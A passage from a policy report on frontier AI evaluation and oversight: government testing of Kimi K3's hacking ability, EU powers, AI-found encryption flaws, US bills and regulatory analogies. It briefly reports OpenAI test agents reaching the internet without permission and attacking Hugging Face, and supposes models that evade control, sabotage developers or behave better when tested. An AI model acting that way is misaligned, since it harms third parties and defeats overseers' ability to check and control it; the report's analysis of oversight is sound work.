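Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best models, but the size of the gap depended on the skill. By the rule of three, its zero successes out of 41 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which is still far below the best models. In the simulated attack, its one success in ten is hard to distinguish from the two in ten that GPT-5.5 achieved that spring. A model that people would soon be able to download was therefore close to what only the best closed models could do a few months earlier, at least on this task.

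UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The test simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately left open, so success doesn't mean that the model could break into a well-defended bank. But many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks either, and the executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as needing help.

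The two institutes called the results preliminary. They ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't compare the products that customers can use.

The test shows that government bodies can produce a useful assessment in days, but can do little with it when the developer is abroad. The results came out four days before the planned publication of the weights, and neither institute could delay publication.

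### The wider network

Both institutes belong to a network with counterparts in Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. China is not a member. The network's members met in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance on evaluating models, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods matter because two governments that test the same model with different tools or token limits can easily reach different results.

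Some members do work other than assessing models. Japan AISI, for example, has published guidance for organisations on responding to AI incidents. It adds two criteria to the usual ones for computer security: whether people can see what a system is doing, and whether they can contain it. The guidance would have been useful to OpenAI in July.

Joint tests of unreleased American models would be more valuable than tests of models already on the market, but the joint tests depend on the answer to Conner's question about foreign governments. If the secret framework stops developers from sharing covered models abroad, AISI could lose early access to the models it most needs to test, and the United States would lose a well-funded second opinion.

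### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office has the strongest written powers of these bodies. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can require developers of general-purpose models to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

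After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge the Office by its record. The powers may already have some effect, since a developer is more likely to answer an informal question if it knows that a fine could follow. But like the reports under the EU Code, they do little about a model that a company uses only internally. Europe's intelligence services also belong to national governments, not to the Commission, so the Office may know less than the NSA about who is likely to misuse a model,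 even when it can find out more about the model itself.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026, developers discovered a risk and told the US government, which then had to decide what to ask of them. This is probably the best available example of how developers and the government depend on each other.

In July Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes how researchers using Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both with little danger.

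The next findings were more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies have restricted access to the findings and don't intend to publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

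The NSA reportedly also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times story relayed in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. He adds that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

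The NSA has since denied that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). However, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The companies' own statement announced no pause.

A pause would have left less for a spy to steal and given people time to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their switch in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. However, the weaknesses have always existed, and a laboratory in another country could have found them during the pause. Defenders would then have known less about what they faced. Whether the benefits outweigh this risk depends mainly on how far behind the other laboratories are, which an intelligence agency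 can judge better than either company.

The government's public warnings were harder to follow. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information in its own notice. The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if only an attacker with enormous computing power could exploit the weaknesses, which would fit VandeHei's account. But a hospital or a bank deciding how fast to replace its encryption shouldn't have to work this out from news reports.

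The government learned all this because the companies looked for the weaknesses and chose to report them. The executive order required neither step. The 30-day review would not have been a reliable substitute, because the models had not been released and might never be. A developer that never tested its models' cryptographic skills would have had nothing to report.

### Money, staff and politics

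The US Center's budget of about $10 million a year limits what it can do. METR raised about seven times as much, $71 million in commitments, in six months. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year in salary and overheads (an illustrative figure), the Center's budget would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support. This is some evidence that developers don't regard it as a nuisance, or perhaps that they would prefer one federal tester to many state regulators.

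The NSA has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and personnel to test the best models for weaknesses. This is a fair reply to the claim that governments lack expertise, but only for cyberattacks and code-breaking. Skill in those areas gives the NSA no obvious advantage in judging whether a model could help someone grow a virus, and neither code-breaking nor virology has much to do with whether a model would sabotage its developer. AISI shows that a government can recruit people to study those questions if it pays for them.

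Concerns about political pressure are harder to answer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the Center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the Center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for findings that readers couldn't trust.

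The pressure could also work against a developer. After the June directive, Combs (2026) asked in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* whether the stated reason was the real one. The public evidence doesn't settle this, which is a weakness of the process. A government that publishes no reasons can't easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

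The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. An official who wanted to protect a carmaker would have to explain away results that anyone can read. Publication makes political interference much easier to notice, though it can't prevent it.

### Secrecy and leaks

The government has good reasons to keep the cyber benchmark secret. Publishing it would help developers train for the test, and some of the questions might reveal unpatched vulnerabilities. These reasons don't apply to the whole framework. Without revealing any test questions, the White House could publish who makes each decision, how long a review takes, how a developer can challenge the result and how many models the NSA has examined.

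Keeping the framework secret also favours large developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have read it, but that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that can't find out whether the framework will cover its next model may have to plan for a month's delay that a larger competitor knows it can avoid. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework.

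Leaks are another danger. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models and of cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. The order makes access conditional on protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risks, but these protections aren't public. The risk also depends on what the government holds. For many tests, an agency only needs to send prompts to a model on the developer's computers, so a thief who broke into the agency would not find the weights there. Stolen test results could still be very damaging. A precise account of how a model found a weakness in encryption might be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than the model itself.

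### Setting the standard and judging by it

Mingyan Liu raises a different problem in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). As she reads the order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts in a position to catch a mistake.

Suppose the benchmark left out one kind of attack because its designers thought models were still poor at it. A model that was good at only that kind would score below the threshold, and the people checking the score, who would share the designers' assumption, could repeat the test many times without noticing the error. A separate team that chose its own tests would be more likely to find the gap.

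The NSA's interests could also affect where it sets the threshold. If it wants access to all models, it has a reason to set the threshold low so that more of them are covered, but if the administration has promised not to burden industry, it also has a reason to set it high. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out, and nobody can check whether they do while the threshold is secret.

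One reply is that the director has to consult several other officials, who could object. This protects against careless decisions more than technical errors, since most of those officials would depend on the NSA's own analysis. A better reply is that few people outside the agency have both the security clearance and the skill to review its work, and that any review takes time. A ten-day outside check would use up a third of the longest access period the order allows. Liu, who wants federally funded research centres to do the checking, accepts that it would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

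She also criticizes the order for containing no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, who get a powerful model before everyone else. A power company with early access could repair its systems before attackers get a similar model, but a competitor that the government and the developer passed over would have no way to find out why.

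## Who should assess, and who should act on the result

Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets a standard and judges models by it. Developers combine more roles than that. Anthropic, for example, chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, estimates the risk and decides whether to release the model, although outsiders check parts of the work. Most proposals for reform would take some of these roles away from developers. The proposals are easier to compare if the work is split into five jobs.

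### Five jobs

Keeping a restaurant's fridge safe involves all five. The city sets the standard, a maximum temperature. Kitchen staff collect the evidence by recording the temperature each morning. The manager judges whether the food is safe, an inspector checks that judgement, and the city can close the restaurant. People accept that the staff read the thermometer, but they would object if the restaurant also chose the maximum temperature and hired the inspector.

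| Job | What it needs most | Who seems best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Authority, and independence from developers | Government, with technical advice from developers and evaluators |
| Gathering evidence | Access and speed | The developer, plus outsiders running their own tests |
| Judging the risk | Skill, and a view of all the evidence | The developer for a first estimate, with government help on who the attackers are |
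| Checking the judgement | Independence, and the same evidence | Evaluators whom the developer neither chooses nor pays |
| Deciding what follows | Authority and speed | The developer from day to day, with a government that can overrule it |

The standard is partly a question of values, because most of the people a pandemic would kill have no share in the profits from the model. A government has a better claim to set it than a company or a nonprofit. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards with mandatory independent audits.

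Judging a risk is also different from deciding what to do about it. Two people can agree that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster and still disagree about whether to release it. Technical skill helps evaluators estimate the risk but gives them no special right to decide whether to release the model.

Speed is the main reason to leave some decisions with developers. When OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, only OpenAI could have switched them off within minutes. A government order would have taken much longer, even if officials had known about the attack.

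### Developers assess, public bodies verify

California's SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose information about it, which public bodies can then check. Singer and colleagues call this "trust but verify". Companies have much of the relevant expertise, and a legislature that wrote detailed technical rules today would probably get some of them wrong. The law is meant to give legislators evidence for writing better rules later.

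Verification is the weak part, because an official who reads a company's summary may notice a contradiction but can't notice a problem the company has missed. An honest summary from Anthropic in early 2026 would have described the bioweapon filters as working, because nobody there knew about the gap. Supporters can fairly reply that this calls for better verification, and Singer and colleagues do want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. But this leaves open who should do the verifying.

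People qualified to assess these risks often move between the institutions involved. Since the Carnegie study was finished, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives developers' reports.

### Research centres that the government funds

Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research and development centres assess the models. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, do research for a government sponsor under agreements that restrict outside work. They don't need developers' money, so they have no stake in whether a model passes. Security agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government authorises cloud services after an outside assessment.

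The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors the centres Liu has in mind, and they already work with the agencies whose judgements they would check. A centre might hesitate to tell an important client that its threshold is wrong. But Liu mainly wants to catch technical errors, and a centre could do that even if it avoided political disputes. Her proposal is less convincing for threats other than cyberattack, because the experience she cites is in AI and cybersecurity.

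### Licensed private evaluators

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in July, would create a market in evaluation. The July text would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to license "independent verification organizations", which would judge whether the very largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Applicants for a license would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain how they would assess a developer.

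Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that this lets evaluation improve along with the science. The law would set the goal but not the test method, evaluators would compete to find better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any evaluator whose work was poor.

But evaluators may compete to be lenient instead, because a developer that dislikes a verdict can hire someone else next time. The threat of losing a licence helps only if bad work is likely to be exposed. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator earns $20 million a year from a developer and would lose that client by failing its model. The evaluator's licence is worth $100 million, and a lenient verdict has a 5% chance of being exposed. Leniency then costs the evaluator $5 million on average, while honesty costs it $20 million. The chance of exposure would have to be above 20% for honesty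 to be more profitable. A wrong verdict about a catastrophic risk might not be exposed until the catastrophe happened.

The July text offers a partial remedy: an evaluator whose client's model proves inadequately protected can keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives evaluators a reason to report problems in writing, though some might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness. The regulator could address the problem more directly by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from an industry levy, so that no developer could reward a lenient evaluator.

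The audit market is already forming without a licensing law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Examiners inside the company

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes placing federal examiners inside the companies developing the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models during development. The proposal is based on the supervision of banks and nuclear plants and on the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in its contractors' factories. Several agencies would also create a common scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level.

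Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* uses a fictional company, Unicorn AI, to describe how such a system might work. A team of 10 to 12 examiners is based permanently at the company. The examiners get to know the company well enough to ask why an evaluation that used to take six weeks now takes two, but they don't approve research or products. A separate team from a national laboratory tests each new model before the company uses it internally, and again before release. The company gives 45 days' notice, and the testers have 30 days with a version whose safeguards are turned off.

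In the story, the testers find that the model has crossed a hacking threshold, whereas Unicorn's own tests had found it just short. Unicorn's published framework requires it to halt internal use, and it has seven days to propose a remedy. Because the government is enforcing a promise the company made, the government doesn't need to prove during a dispute that the model is dangerous.

The permanent team may be more valuable than the tests before use. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a rule that applied only when a model was ready for use might not have covered it. An on-site examiner could have heard about the unauthorised message board in May and asked why testing was continuing.

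Examiners who spend years at a company may start to see things its way. Rotating them would help, as would keeping them separate from the testers, who see many companies and have no daily relationship with any. Staffing is harder because the right people are scarce. With Unicorn, the scheme covers twelve companies, so the permanent teams alone would need 120 to 144 people. At an illustrative $400,000 each, they would cost $48 million to $58 million a year, which is about five times the US Center's whole budget but a small sum for a government.

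Secrecy is also a problem. The dispute at Unicorn never becomes public, so outsiders can't tell whether the examiners were strict or gave in. Publishing a short notice of each finding after the company has fixed the problem would reveal few secrets and let outsiders judge the examiners' record.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) combines several of these ideas. Developers would test every model, qualified third parties would assess them independently, and government testing before release would be mandatory for models at the true frontier. Matching scrutiny to risk makes sense when skilled people are scarce, but somebody has to decide which models are at the frontier before anyone has tested them fully.

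### The bills before Congress

According to Hashim and colleagues, three serious bills on frontier AI were under consideration by 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who approves the evaluators | What lets the government block a model | Status |
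|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | No licence needed | The Commerce Secretary considers the risk unacceptable | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator sets up the system | Every covered model needs approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The Under Secretary of Commerce, in the July text | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version | Trahan has revised it |
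| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Nobody; they register and certify themselves | A federal court agrees that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | Leaked on 16 October; Anthropic promised changes |

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The US Center could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

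The act's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect after 18 months. If the recent trend on Epoch AI's capability index continued, the best models would improve by about 21 points in that time, more than four times the jump that came with Claude Fable 5.2.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk deserves more attention than it has received. Under the July text, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people, or 10,000 expected deaths, and its medical discoveries are expected to save 20,000 lives. The model could pass this test. Many people would reject that trade-off, particularly if the company supplied the estimate of benefits.

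The July text also lets the regulator raise the training compute threshold at which the law applies, but not lower it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year (an illustrative rate), developers could train an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the compute. That model could fall outside the law while being just as dangerous.

### What Anthropic asked for

In June Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and for legal authority to block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* specified at least one "qualified" evaluator for each frontier developer. The draft bill it circulated in the autumn was weaker on both points. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the details. Under the draft, developers could pay their evaluators as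 long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. That risk would have to exceed SB 53's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control.

The department could then ask a federal court to block the model. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI. It would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators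 or for safety, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

The export-control order in June gave Anthropic a reason to want a judge involved. But if a court with no background in the case had to rule first, it could take weeks to understand the technical evidence while the model stayed in use. It would be better to let the government issue an emergency order immediately, with written reasons, and have the order expire after perhaps two weeks unless a judge extended it. A developer would then lose at most two weeks to a baseless order.

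After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Hashim also credits the draft with handling security, containment failures and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

### The chances of a law

In September, sources told Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) that only a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance before 2027. Days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. The newer bills leave stronger state laws in place, a large change since July. That month, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework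 yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing because it overrode so many state laws.

Democrats won the November midterm elections and take control of Congress in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In early December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. A bill will also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Trump has called for the industry to police itself on safety, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). But his administration has used export controls to suspend two models and set a deadline for hiring auditors, so his position is hard to predict.

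### Banks

Supporters of embedded examiners often cite the Federal Reserve, whose supervisors work closely with the largest banks. But supervisors with close access don't always act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. They had gathered the evidence and judged the risk but failed at the last of the five jobs.

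AI examiners would have a harder task than bank supervisors, who can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio. No such ratio exists for how dangerous a model is. The harm could also be harder to undo. The government made sure that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors got all their money back, but it couldn't restore what the victims of a pandemic had lost.

### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and had them at Davis-Besse while acid was corroding the reactor's lid. In late 2001 the Commission's staff suspected cracks in the equipment above the reactor and drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until February. The Commission's inspector general later criticised the agency for seeming to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant,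 when the law required reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

Nuclear inspectors can compare a plant with the detailed design in its licence, and the design changes slowly, but nobody can write an equivalent description of how a frontier model should work inside. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which is measurable. The proposed hazard scale for AI has no comparable quantity and would have to rely on test scores, but models outgrow the tests and may be able to manipulate the results.

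### Aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known example of the risk of letting a company do the regulator's work. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on the agency's behalf, and Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA did not fully understand the final version. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

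Delegation was only part of the failure. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. By then a public body had the evidence, an assessment of the risk and the authority to act.

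The case for delegation is stronger for AI in one way, because regulators know less about frontier models than the FAA knows about aircraft and so depend even more on the company's experts. It is weaker in other ways, because AI has neither the agreed safety standards nor the decades of accident data that the FAA and Boeing had, and because a model, unlike an aircraft, can recognise a test and behave better on it. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of one type, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

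### Acting before the evidence is in

Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. With most products, regulators can wait for some injuries, learn from them and tighten the rules, but with pandemics the harm from waiting would be far too great.

Early rules can go wrong too. A threshold based on training compute can become outdated if developers find other ways to make models more capable, and companies may then spend years complying with a rule that no longer covers the dangerous models.

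The dilemma is less severe for measures that are easy to reverse. Congress can repeal a reporting requirement that proves useless, and a developer that holds back a harmless model for a month can release it the month after. But publishing a model's weights is permanent. So it makes sense to require evidence early, accepting some short, unnecessary delays, and to require much more evidence before any irreversible step.

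### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. Suppose regulators review 100 models, of which five are dangerous. Tests show that 60 are safe and one is dangerous. The results for the other 39 are unclear, and four of those models are dangerous.

If the government has to prove danger, it blocks only one model, and four of the five dangerous ones reach the public. If developers have to prove safety, all five are held back, along with 35 harmless ones. The stricter rule is better if releasing a dangerous model is at least about nine times as bad as holding back a harmless one (35 / 4 ≈ 9). A model that might help cause a pandemic seems to meet that condition easily, but one whose worst likely effect is more spam may not.

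The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a model's risks. If a developer can release its model unless the government proves it dangerous, the developer benefits from unclear evidence and has little reason to pay for a test that might settle the question. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, better tests let it release sooner.

The objection is that requiring proof of safety could amount to a ban that Congress never openly voted for, because nobody knows how to prove some kinds of safety, especially against loss of control. Under a standard of reasonable assurance, like the one for nuclear plants, developers would need a good argument instead of certainty. The regulator would also need a deadline, or it could block a model by never replying. In the Unicorn story, the company may go ahead if the testers find nothing within 30 days. This protects developers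 from endless delay, but it puts the burden of proof back on the government whenever the testers run out of time.

A fixed trigger avoids the argument by linking an event to an action in advance. For example, if an agent reaches the internet without permission, the test stops until someone outside the team approves a restart. This rule would have stopped OpenAI's test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Fixed triggers work well for events that anyone can verify, such as a filter that isn't running. They work less well for capability levels, because tests saturate and companies can redefine a threshold as a model approaches it.

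These rules can be combined. Fixed triggers suit observable failures. Developers should have to show reasonable assurance of safety for the few most capable models and before any irreversible step. For ordinary models, it is reasonable to require the government to justify intervening. The MONITOR Act comes closest to putting the burden of proof on developers, while Anthropic's draft puts nearly all of it on the government.

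### Across borders

A national regulator can't stop a company abroad from publishing a model, as British and American testers found with Kimi K3. International arrangements so far mostly concern evidence. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

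Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Agreeing on a common standard that quickly would be very hard, and governments are even less likely to let an international body block their companies' models. They would find it much easier to share incident alerts and test methods. This would also help countries without their own testing bodies learn what a model can do before people there start using it.
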